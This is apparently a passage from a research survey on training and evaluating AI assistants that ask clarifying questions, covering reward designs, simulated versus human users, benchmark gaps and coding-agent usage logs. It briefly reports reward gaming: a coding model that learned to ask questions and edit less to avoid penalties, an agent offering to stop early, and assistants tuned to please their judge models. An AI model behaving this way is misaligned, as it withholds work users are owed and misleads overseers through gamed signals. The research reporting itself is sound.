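$$\mathrm{IG}_t = \log P(y^* \mid h_t) - \log P(y^* \mid h_t \setminus u_t)$$

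If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 80%, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. CIGAsk multiplies this by 0.3, so the question scores about 0.42. CIGAsk can calculate this gain only in training because the calculation requires the correct answer, whereas REVOIR estimates a question's value during the conversation.

In one example, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, and a table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. A prompted model asks for more context, the simulated user repeats the request, and the model gives a wrong total. The trained model asks which period the user means, the user answers 2019, and the model gives the right figure.

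This reward says nothing about conversations in which the model never asks. Li and colleagues therefore add a second one, based on labels that mark each request as ambiguous or clear:

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

They tested each part on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. The answer score, from 0 to 1, measures word overlap with the correct answer.

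| Version, using Qwen2.5-7B | Asks if ambiguous | Asks if clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to choose, no training | 33% | 41% | 0.481 |
| Neither added reward | 9% | 4% | 0.683 |
| Reward for useful replies only | 17% | 4% | 0.736 |
| Reward for when to ask only | 76% | 17% | 0.744 |
| Both (CIGAsk) | 87% | 26% | 0.795 |

The untrained model asked more often about clear requests than about ambiguous ones. Another prompt, which told it to always ask first, lowered the answer score to 0.177. After training on example conversations, the model never asked. Rewarding useful replies improved its questions, but it still didn't ask about most ambiguous requests. The labels had the larger effect on how often the model asked.

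CIGAsk still asks too many questions for some uses. If only 16% of requests were ambiguous, as in PACIFIC, about three in five of the model's clarifying questions would concern requests that were already clear. A model can ask often without this problem. When Li and colleagues used the same method with Gemma-2-9B, the model asked for clarification on 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones. Each result comes from a single training run, so the difference may be partly chance.

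The method also depends on good labels. In a real conversation, whether a request is ambiguous depends on the person and what they care about, so there may be no correct label for an annotator to record in advance.

### Learning under a limit on questions

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* avoids such labels by creating the missing information itself. It removes between 1 and 15 details from the description of a photograph and turns the rest into a short request. After questioning the simulated user, the assistant writes its own full description, and its reward is the share of the missing details it recovers:

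$$u = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \chi_i(y)$$

Here $k$ is the number of missing details, and $\chi_i(y)$ is 1 if a judge finds detail $i$ in the final description $y$ and 0 otherwise.

During training, the assistant could ask one question for each missing detail. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* reports that the trained assistant recovered 78% of the missing details on new images, compared with 28% before training. When it couldn't ask questions, it recovered 14%, and the untrained model recovered 15%, so training improved its interaction rather than its guessing.

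The assistant did worse when it could choose when to stop asking questions. It could ask up to two per missing detail, but on average it asked fewer than under the fixed limit, and the share of details it recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower, depending on the training and the simulated user. This is probably because the number of questions was always set for the assistant during training, so it never received a reward for deciding well when to stop.

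The researchers also trained an assistant with impatient simulated users, who stop answering at an unpredictable point, hoping it would learn to ask the most valuable questions first. This training gave no clear benefit. In tests with impatient users, the assistant recovered 66% of the details, while the one trained with patient users recovered 69%.

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) reports a more extreme case of stopping too early. The model has to work out which thing a user is referring to, which can take several questions. In one of the GRPO training runs, the model stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 practice conversations. By the end of the run, it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed two or three. Its reward was still 0.881, not far below another training method's average of 0.918. A model can therefore earn a high average reward even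 if it answers too early in the harder cases.

### Fewer questions, but longer ones

In the image study's trial with people, 76 participants looked at a picture, wrote a request for it and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. Each played three rounds with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one.

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
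| Time | 8.9 minutes | 7.3 minutes |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity to the target description | 0.018 | 0.035 |

People got closer to the target with fewer answers and in less time, but they had more to read and write. After statistical adjustment, the trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer. The reward may have encouraged this, because training limited the number of questions but did not penalize their length. CollabLLM's penalty for tokens would count both the questions and the answers.

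The trial is good evidence that the assistant learned what to ask people who took no part in its training. It provides little evidence about when an assistant should stop asking, because this one asked on every turn and the participants decided when to end the conversation. Participants could also look at the target picture throughout, so they knew exactly what they wanted, as the Minecraft builders did with their blueprint.

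### What success with a simulated user establishes

With a simulated user, researchers can measure things they usually can't in a trial with people. They know the hidden goal exactly, so they can count what the assistant failed to find out. They can also repeat a conversation with only one reply changed, or remove the questions, as the image study did. A good result in such a test shows that the model can learn to get information from a partner who has it and answers truthfully.

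An assistant trained with one simulated user may not work as well with a different user. *When and What to Ask* (2026) uses the same fixed model to play the user and score the replies in both training and testing, so only the tasks are new in testing. When Andukuri and colleagues tried other models as the user, their assistant's win rate dropped from 72% to 65% with one and 62% with another. Qian and colleagues found that assistants trained with the open model Qwen3-32B as the user also worked well with GPT-4o. They report good results with real users too, but *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* notes that only five people took part.

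Training with a poor simulated user can also make an assistant ask less often. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 3-billion-parameter model as the simulated user, the share of ambiguous requests on which their assistant asked a question fell from 87% to 46%. The small model's answer matched the user's real intention in only one of eight cases checked, so good questions earned little reward. A 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly in all eight cases, and the assistant trained with it did almost as well as the one trained with GPT-4o.

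Real people also leave things out, which most simulated users rarely do. Bao and colleagues imitated this by replacing about 40% of the sentences in a simulated user's replies with a note that they were inaudible. The simulated user didn't know which sentences had been lost. With these gaps, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with full replies completed 75% of its booking tasks instead of 86%. Training with the incomplete replies didn't reliably help, and the same model trained that way also completed 75%.

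A prompt that warned the model about incomplete replies made it ask about five times as often after a gap, but its success hardly changed. The model couldn't tell which details it was missing, and it marked as missing about half of those it had already received. A model with this weakness would ask people to repeat themselves, which some of CollabLLM's users complained about.

Bao and colleagues had more success when the model wrote down, before each action, what the task required, what was still missing and how it was trying to get it. Their method, STAGPO, uses these notes to find turns in different conversations where the model was in the same situation, and gives more credit to those that led to better results. With incomplete replies, the 4-billion-parameter model's success on booking tasks rose to 82%. On online retail tasks, it rose only from 39% to 43%.

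## Human trials of training and testing with simulated users

Bao and colleagues tested their assistants only with simulated users, as most studies of this kind do. Such tests assume that practice with a simulated user makes an assistant better for real people, and that an assistant succeeds about as often with people as with a simulated user. Trials with people can check both assumptions.

### Changing only the simulated user

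Suh and colleagues examined the effect on training. They trained several copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. All the simulated users were versions of one 14-billion-parameter language model:

- In plain role-play, the model had only a goal and an instruction to act like a user.
- With real openings, a person's actual first message began the conversation and the model wrote the rest.
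- With personas, the instruction also gave the model a character, such as an impatient user who wants short answers.
- The fitted simulator had learned to predict what users wrote in about 269,000 real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots.

Each conversation had a hidden goal, such as making a text more concise. After up to five exchanges, two other language models that were given the goal scored the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. The assistant's reward was the average of their scores.

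The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. Participants chose a topic from a list and answered a few questions about it, such as who would read it. Two anonymous assistants replied to each message side by side. The participant picked the better reply and continued the conversation from that reply, for at least five turns. The table shows how often people preferred the assistant named first, with a tie counting as half a win.

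| Comparison | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with plain role-play, against the original | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the fitted simulator, against the original | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fitted simulator, against plain role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Since the assistants differed only in their simulated users, the simulator most likely caused these preferences. Each assistant came from a single training run, so chance may also have contributed. But when the researchers repeated the training with an even smaller assistant, the ranking on an automatic benchmark was the same.

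The fitted simulator's conversations also began with a real person's message, which gave it a second advantage over plain role-play. The WildBench benchmark helps separate the effects of these two advantages. It contains 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes the final reply, and other language models check that reply against a list of about 11 requirements.

| Simulated user in training | Wins against the original | Requirements met |
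|---|---|---|
| None (the original assistant) | – | 51.1% |
| Plain role-play | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-play with real openings | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-play with personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fitted simulator | 68.4% | 61.5% |

Real opening messages account for some of the improvement. Realistic follow-up messages matter too, because the assistant trained with the fitted simulator beat the one trained with real opening messages in 60% of comparisons. The human trial left out the two better kinds of role-play, and people might have preferred assistants trained with them to the original. Even for plain role-play, the confidence interval extends to a win rate of almost 55%, about the same as on WildBench.

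The fitted simulator had its largest advantage over plain role-play in creative writing and editing, where success depends on what the user likes. The two did not differ significantly in mathematics and coding.

### Larger and unfamiliar simulators

Using a more capable model to play the simulated users did not produce a better assistant. With the model Suh and colleagues originally used for the personas, the assistant met 57.7% of the requirements. It met 57.5% with a newer model of the same size and 59.2% with a 32-billion-parameter model, and neither result differed significantly from the original. They suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently but not more like a user.

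Assistants trained with fitted simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the requirements, respectively. The largest simulator produced a significantly better assistant than either of the others.

The researchers also paired assistants with simulated users not seen in training, including another simulator fitted to later conversations. The table gives average scores out of 100.

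| Assistant trained with | Tested with plain role-play | Tested with the fitted simulator | Tested with the later fitted simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulator | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Plain role-play | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Role-play with personas | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Fitted simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

The differences between the trained assistants show up in tests with fitted simulators but not in tests with plain role-play. In conversations with the fitted simulator, they also grew with each turn.

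These tests still exaggerated the benefit of training with plain role-play. The assistant trained that way scored 12 points more than the original when tested with the later fitted simulator, but people had no clear preference between the two. This may be because the language models that scored these conversations had also provided the reward in training, so the assistants had learned to respond in ways those models scored highly.

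Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without any simulated user. It wrote single replies to real conversations, and the same language models scored each reply. On WildBench, this assistant did about as well as the one trained with the fitted simulator, winning 49.3% of comparisons between them. Single replies may therefore improve more from practice with real people's messages than from practice in holding a conversation. However, WildBench scores only the last reply, which favours single-reply training. In whole conversations with simulated users, the assistant trained with the fitted simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher. No human trial compared these two assistants.

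The human trial measured which replies people preferred, and this is only indirect evidence of how well the assistant worked out what they wanted. Participants often described the assistant trained with the fitted simulator as personal and aware of the context, but some found its replies too long. All the assistants were small models, and a larger model that already handles varied messages may gain less from this training. A fitted simulator can also become less realistic during training, because as the assistant changes, their conversations become less like those the simulator learned from.

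### People in place of a simulated customer

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined how simulated users affect testing. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop. The customer is given written instructions, such as to return an item. The agent can look up and change the company's records but has to follow the company's rules. It succeeds if it leaves the records exactly as expected and gives the customer any required information.

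The researchers gave the customer's instructions to 451 people, who together covered each of the 165 tasks three times. They also had 31 language models play the customer. The agent was always GPT-5.2. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%.

In one task, which was to return an air purifier, the agent asked for a name and postcode, and the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the customer, answered in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in one message. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers create an "easy mode", because they cooperate, reveal a lot early and rarely get annoyed. An assistant that has to infer a goal therefore faces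 much less uncertainty with such a customer than with a person.

To measure how closely a simulator resembles people, the researchers average six scores from 0 to 100 into the User-Sim Index:

$$\mathrm{USI} = \frac{1}{6}\Big(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1-\mathrm{ECE}) + \mathrm{Eval}\Big)$$

The four $D$ scores compare behaviour:

- $D_1$ covers communication style, such as politeness and the length of messages.
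- $D_2$ covers how much information the customer gives and how early.
- $D_3$ covers clarification, including signs of uncertainty, questions and objections.
- $D_4$ covers reactions to errors, such as frustration, accusations and changes of plan.

Each $D$ score is the average of several measures. If a measure has the value $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, its score is

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

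For example, people used polite words in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o did so in 49.0%, which gives a score of about 48, where 100 is a perfect match.

ECE, the calibration error, measures the gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, calculate the gap at each level, and average the gaps, giving more weight to levels with more tasks. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings of the same conversations.

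The table compares three simulators with the level of agreement among separate groups of people. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of all 31 models. Other researchers fitted UserLM-8B to the messages of real chatbot users.

| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 50.8 |
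| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 62.0 |

Communication style accounts for about 7 of the 16.7 points between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people, though a polite customer isn't necessarily easier to understand than a blunt one. Information and clarification, which affect what an assistant can learn about the goal, together account for about 4 points. The index is therefore a rough guide to how useful a simulator is for testing assistants that infer goals. It also compares averages, so a simulator that always behaves like the average person could score highly.

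Telling a simulator to behave more like a person didn't fix the problem. In a small test of 50 tasks, the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. It became less polite and held back more information, as people do, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Differences between groups of people

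People also differ from each other. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the benchmark's shopping tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose the tasks so that the agent's average success rate with a simulated customer was 50%, and compared the results using a similar calibration error.

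| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference between the two American groups remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English in that age group took part. The differences between countries were not significant.

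Cases in which the agent chose the right action but got its details wrong were more common when it served speakers of African American Vernacular English. The study can't separate the effects of dialect and race, because the researchers recruited white speakers of one dialect and Black speakers of the other. Whichever explains the difference, a developer who tests only with a simulated customer would see a single success rate of 50% and not learn that the agent served one group much worse.

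The agent's success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. On the full set of shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulators. This complicates the idea that simulators make an agent look better than it is. Some people may have misread or forgotten their instructions, which wouldn't happen in the same way to someone returning their own purchase. In the trial by Zhou and colleagues, people judged the task successful in 71% of the conversations that the benchmark counted as failures. So the gap between 63.6% and 77.8% probably reflects participants' mistakes in playing customers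 and the benchmark's strict scoring, as well as the difficulty of serving real customers.

Real customers may also be harder to serve than these participants, because they can be unsure what they want. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to filter out careless participants, which may have left those who were easier to serve. In a check of 51 conversations, the model rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable.

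### Why fitted user models scored low

The low scores of UserLM-8B and other specialised user models seem to conflict with the trial by Suh and colleagues, in which training with a fitted simulator produced the better assistant. UserLM-8B is the closest comparison because Suh and colleagues' simulator follows the same method and uses the same collection of conversations. The other specialised models were trained differently, and one of them learned to play literary characters.

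The two studies gave their simulators different tasks. In open conversation, the simulated user has one short goal and can pursue it in many ways, whereas a τ-bench customer has to follow detailed instructions and report names and order numbers correctly. UserLM-8B sometimes opened the conversation as if it were the customer service agent. It also sounded certain in 10.6% of its messages, compared with 1.0% for people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the agent's low success with the specialised models to those models' difficulty in following complex instructions. Suh and colleagues expect their own simulator to have the same problem on τ-bench.

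The studies also measured different things. A simulator can teach an assistant something useful without resembling people in every respect. Suh and colleagues compared nine measures of simulators' likeness to people with the quality of the trained assistants, and found that only some were related to quality. Simulators tended to train better assistants when their messages were closer to people's in meaning and length, and when they ended conversations at more realistic points. Similarity in word length and use of capital letters did not predict the assistants' quality.

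The most likely explanation is that a fitted simulator works best in the kind of conversation it learned from. To test this, researchers would need to fit a simulator to real customer service conversations, train an agent with it, and have people use the agent.

### Why CollabLLM's trial had a different result

CollabLLM also trained with a role-playing simulator, yet the 201 people in its trial were more satisfied with it than with the original model and finished sooner. Suh and colleagues used the same three kinds of writing task and adapted their scoring instructions from that study, so the tasks don't explain the different results. Several other things varied:

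| | CollabLLM's trial | Trial by Suh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
| Role-playing user | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-14B |
| Reward | Match with a hidden finished document, engagement and brevity | Helpfulness, as two language models judged it |
| What each person compared | Nothing, since each used one assistant | Two replies at every turn |
| What people reported | Satisfaction and the quality of their document | The better of the two replies |

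Laidlaw and colleagues argue that rating one reply at a time can hide the value of a question, and the way people compared the assistants could have the same effect. If a participant preferred one assistant's draft to the other's question, the conversation continued from the draft and the participant never answered the question. However, participants in the trial by Suh and colleagues described the assistant trained with plain role-play as thorough but stiff, with complete drafts and many bullet points, which suggests that it may not have asked many questions.

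The reward is a more plausible explanation. CollabLLM's reward depended on recovering details of the hidden document, and a cooperative simulated user was enough for it to learn to ask for them. A general helpfulness score, by contrast, can also rise because the drafts are longer or tidier. The image study with 76 people fits this explanation, since its reward also depended on recovering hidden details.

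The difference in baselines may also have contributed, since the 8-billion-parameter model may have been better able to use what it learned. No trial has varied the reward and the simulator separately. CollabLLM's result shows that role-play can be good enough, but CollabLLM did not train a version with a fitted simulator, which might have done better.

### Simulators trained to be realistic

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, built a simulator that combines fitting with explicit training in difficult behaviour. The training had three stages:

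1. The model learned to predict the user's next message in human conversations.
2. It learned to write a private thought before each message, from a dataset in which people had reported why they sent their messages and how they felt about the replies.
3. It practised a range of simulation tasks, including 13 behaviours found in real conversations, such as keeping a requirement secret, gradually changing the request or failing to answer a clarifying question.

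For each of the 13 behaviours, the model talked to a customer service agent and earned a reward for showing the behaviour naturally and at a suitable moment. It lost points if it described the behaviour instead of acting it out.

Phan and colleagues report that on τ-bench, an agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in 82–84% when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the customer. With simulators built to act as users, including MIMESIS, its success rate was within 10.3 points of its rate with people. So tests with newer general-purpose models as customers still seem to overstate how well an agent does with people, and training a model to act as a user can help even in customer service. But 63.6% is also the rate that Zhou and colleagues measured with people for GPT-5.2. If the figure comes from their trial, part of the gap exists because GPT-5.5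 is a more capable agent than GPT-5.2.

The researchers then trained agents in simulated tasks, with the 9-billion-parameter version of MIMESIS as the simulated user. When tested with nine other language models as users, these agents scored 29.5 on average, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and they did better with every test user. The average reached 31.1 when a coaching model read the simulated user's private thoughts and next message and wrote advice on each of the agent's replies. During training, the agent put more weight on the words that looked better in light of the advice. After training, it didn't need the thoughts or the advice.

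The agents improved with nine unfamiliar users, which is good evidence that they hadn't merely adapted to MIMESIS. But all nine users were language models, and the assistant that Suh and colleagues trained with plain role-play also scored higher with unfamiliar simulators but didn't become clearly better for people.

### Users who say less

Bao and colleagues tested a narrower kind of realism by leaving sentences out of conversations. To find out what would have helped, they returned to 150 points where a missing sentence seemed to contain something the booking required, and continued each conversation in several ways. Restoring the sentence raised success by 11 points. Asking the user once to repeat it recovered 41% of that gain, or 25% in the 105 cases whose labels passed a check. Asking after every gap recovered only 12%, so the agent has to recognise which gaps matter.

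STAGPO, a method that gives credit to individual turns, helped more than practice with incomplete replies did. The table shows how often the agents completed booking tasks when the user's replies were incomplete.

| Training | 2-billion-parameter agent | 4-billion-parameter agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary method, complete replies | 63.7% | 74.6% |
| STAGPO, complete replies | 72.9% | 80.8% |
| STAGPO, incomplete replies | 76.8% | 81.5% |

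With STAGPO, incomplete replies added about four points for the smaller agent and less than one for the larger, which is within the variation between runs. A more realistic simulated user may therefore bring little benefit unless the training method can identify which turns affected the outcome. The simulated gaps were also easier to notice than real omissions, such as a forgotten date, because a marker showed where each sentence had been removed.

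In a small test, Mi, Ma and colleagues (2026) directly compared a simulated user with a human one in *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable*. Their agent controls a simulated household robot and can ask about vague requests, such as fetching "a timekeeping device" from a desk that holds several. It had trained with Gemini as the user. On 50 such tasks, Gemini's replies averaged 30.2 words and the human's averaged 4.3, but the agent succeeded almost as often with the human (27 tasks) as with Gemini (29).

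Short answers can be enough when the question is specific. If the robot asks which of two doughnuts to bring, "the white one" is a sufficient answer. The robot did worse with the human mainly when a reply fitted several similar objects. Only one human user was tested, so we can't tell how the robot would cope with people who answer differently. Also, 50 tasks are too few to rule out a difference of ten percentage points.

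## Records of assistants in everyday use

In most human trials, researchers gave people a goal, such as a blueprint to follow or a customer's instructions. Companies keep records of people who use assistants for their own work. These records cover far more people than any trial, but nobody wrote down what each person wanted, so researchers have to judge from the conversation whether the assistant learned the person's goal.

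Many of the published records come from coding agents, which are language models that edit a user's files and run commands. A turn starts with the user's message and ends when the agent stops, possibly to ask a question. The user can also interrupt the agent.

### When Claude Code stops, and when people stop it

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the company's own coding agent, Claude Code. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted the agent more often on complex tasks, but less often than it asked for clarification.

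Anthropic then had its language model Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and for the agent's stops in 500,000 completed turns. The most common were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
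| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The clearest attempts to learn the hidden goal are offering a choice and clarifying a request, which together make up 48% of the stops. The agent learns nothing about what the person wants from a password. The 32% of interruptions in the first row may include cases where the agent should have asked a question, because the person had to volunteer something it didn't know. But that group also includes corrections of technical mistakes.

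Even when an agent asks a person to choose between approaches, the choice may have little to do with the person's goal. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes a project in which a person used coding agents to make programs run faster. Of the 35 structured questions Claude Code asked, 24 included an option to stop or accept the current state. The large improvements came after the person asked a question that sent the agent to a different part of the problem or rejected a limit it had claimed. This was a single project, but it shows that an agent can use a question to finish early.

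### How people change with experience

People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions.

The two trends are compatible. A user who reviews each action can prevent a mistake by refusing permission, but one who approves actions automatically has to interrupt the agent. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

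Newer figures suggest that people pay more attention to some requests than to others. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits. A plan works much like a question about the goal, since it shows the person what the agent thinks they want before it builds anything. The high rejection rate means people often have something to correct at this point, though they may be changing their minds or objecting to the method.

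In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic approval, with a safety check on each action, the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Part of any later rise in its use will therefore come from the new default rather than from growing trust.

### Why these trends don't show that the questions were good

To judge whether an agent's question helped, researchers need to know what the agent would have done without the answer. Records of everyday use contain only what happened, so they don't include the work an agent would have produced by guessing instead of asking. Researchers also can't tell from the records whether a question would have helped when the agent guessed.

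An agent could also ask more often on complex tasks without recognising its own uncertainty. An agent with a 1% chance of asking at each step, whether or not it needs to, will ask at least once in about 10% of ten-step tasks and 22% of 25-step tasks. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

Several other things could have produced or distorted the trends:

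- Product features affect both rates. In Plan Mode, for example, the agent works out a plan before it changes anything, which may lead to more questions. New users also start with manual approval, so they have less need to interrupt.
- The users changed. Their number doubled between January and mid-February 2026. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who chose to keep using the product, and they may have worked differently from the start.
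- The tasks changed. Experienced users may attempt harder work, which needs more input. Use of OpenAI's coding agent shows how quickly this can happen. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the share of individual users who gave it at least one task worth more than eight hours of expert work rose almost tenfold in about half a year.
- Claude classified the tasks and the reasons for stopping, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the conversations by hand. In a later account of sharing such data with outside researchers, Anthropic warns that the results are sensitive to how a classification question is worded and that errors are hard to catch.

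A rise in the number of questions a model asks can make it look more careful when its training has gone wrong. The company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions to its work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the model learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. It made fewer and fewer edits until the company changed the reward.

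### Independent records of coding agents

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish them. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while people interrupted it in 3.5–5.2%. Anthropic, by contrast, found that the agent asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it.

The definitions probably explain part of the difference. Baumann and colleagues use Claude Code's built-in tool for asking multiple-choice questions as an example of a clarification. If they counted only uses of that tool, they missed questions that the agent wrote as ordinary text at the end of a turn. The users also differ. Everyone in SWE-chat works on public code and chose to install the same logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions come from that tool's developers. Abandoned sessions may also be missing,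 because the logging tool publishes a session only when the user saves code.

According to Baumann and colleagues, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of their messages. Acting first can be better than asking a question when corrections are easy, so this doesn't mean that the agent should have asked each time.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, give a better idea of how many problems a question could have prevented. They used a language model to find 16,118 breakdowns in 20,574 coding sessions. An earlier release of SWE-chat supplied 5,785 of the sessions. In 27% of the breakdowns, the agent had misread what the programmer wanted. In 44% of those cases, the programmer had left out something important and the agent had made a plausible guess. For example, one agent took "pagination" to mean a page that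 keeps loading as the reader scrolls, when the programmer wanted separate pages.

Together, these figures imply that about 12% of the breakdowns involved a wrong guess about an incomplete request, where a question would most obviously have helped. The most common problem, in 38% of breakdowns, was that the agent broke an explicit instruction. In some of these cases, the programmer had told it to stop asking for confirmation, so more questions would have made things worse.

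The 12% is a rough estimate. The language model and human experts agreed on the cause in 72% of the cases the experts checked. The records also leave out programmers who noticed a wrong guess and fixed the code themselves without telling the agent.

### Chatbots compared with human assistants

An assistant's low rate of questions is easier to interpret when compared with the rate for people in the same role. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compared two sets of chatbot logs, WildChat and Bing Chat, with MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person played the assistant. A language model labelled each message by its function.

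| | Chatbot as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's turns that clarify | 2% | 2% |
| User's turns that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant's turns that give more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |
| User's follow-up questions for each one by the assistant | 15.6 | 1.7 |

The chatbots clarified a third as often as their users did, but no less often than the human assistants. They differed more from the human assistants in often giving more than the user had asked for and in rarely asking follow-up questions. Giving more can cover several possible meanings at once, as bringing both lemons and plums does. Follow-up questions seek further information rather than resolve a misunderstanding, so Shaikh and colleagues count them separately from clarifications. A human assistant may need fewer clarifying questions if follow-up questions have already drawn out the details.

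Users had to correct or rephrase their requests more often with the chatbots, and one misunderstanding tended to follow another. In WildChat, 12% of user messages dealt with a misunderstanding, rising to 30% when the user's previous message had also dealt with one. An early clarifying question might prevent repeated corrections, but some requests may be hard to understand however the conversation begins.

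The people who played assistants in MultiWOZ also had different tasks from the chatbots, and the chatbot logs predate current models. People don't always ask when a request is ambiguous. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined a building task in which one person followed another's instructions. When a phrase such as "the previous one" could refer to several things, the builders usually acted on a guess, whereas a language model given the same conversation asked which one was meant. How often people ask for clarification is therefore not a reliable target for an assistant.

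### Who gets good results

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. Claude rated how much each user seemed to know about the task, not how well they could program. A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged that the person achieved their aim and the record contained firm evidence, such as passing tests. The table compares sessions with similar work, value, date, subject and type of occupation.

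| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Abandoned, among sessions that ran into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

An assistant that was good at learning goals should help novices most, since they are least able to say precisely what they need. The gap suggests that Claude Code doesn't fully make up for what novices leave out. People also made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, so the agent depended heavily on their direction.

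However, the study doesn't compare sessions with more and fewer questions, so it can't show whether asking narrows the gap. Novices may also fail for other reasons, such as not recognising a wrong result. Claude rated users' expertise partly by how precise their directions were and who corrected whom, so a session that went badly could make the user look less expert. Anthropic didn't observe whether anyone used the finished work.

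Some of the difficulty people have in expressing a goal may be useful. Anthropic also summarises a study by Stanford researchers of roughly 250,000 Claude conversations, which found that friction often improved the result. When people saw how Claude had attempted a task, they noticed what was unclear in their request and worked out what they wanted. Asking them at the start might not have revealed this, because they didn't know it yet. In the records, though, these corrections look much like ones that a question would have prevented.

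### How records could become evidence

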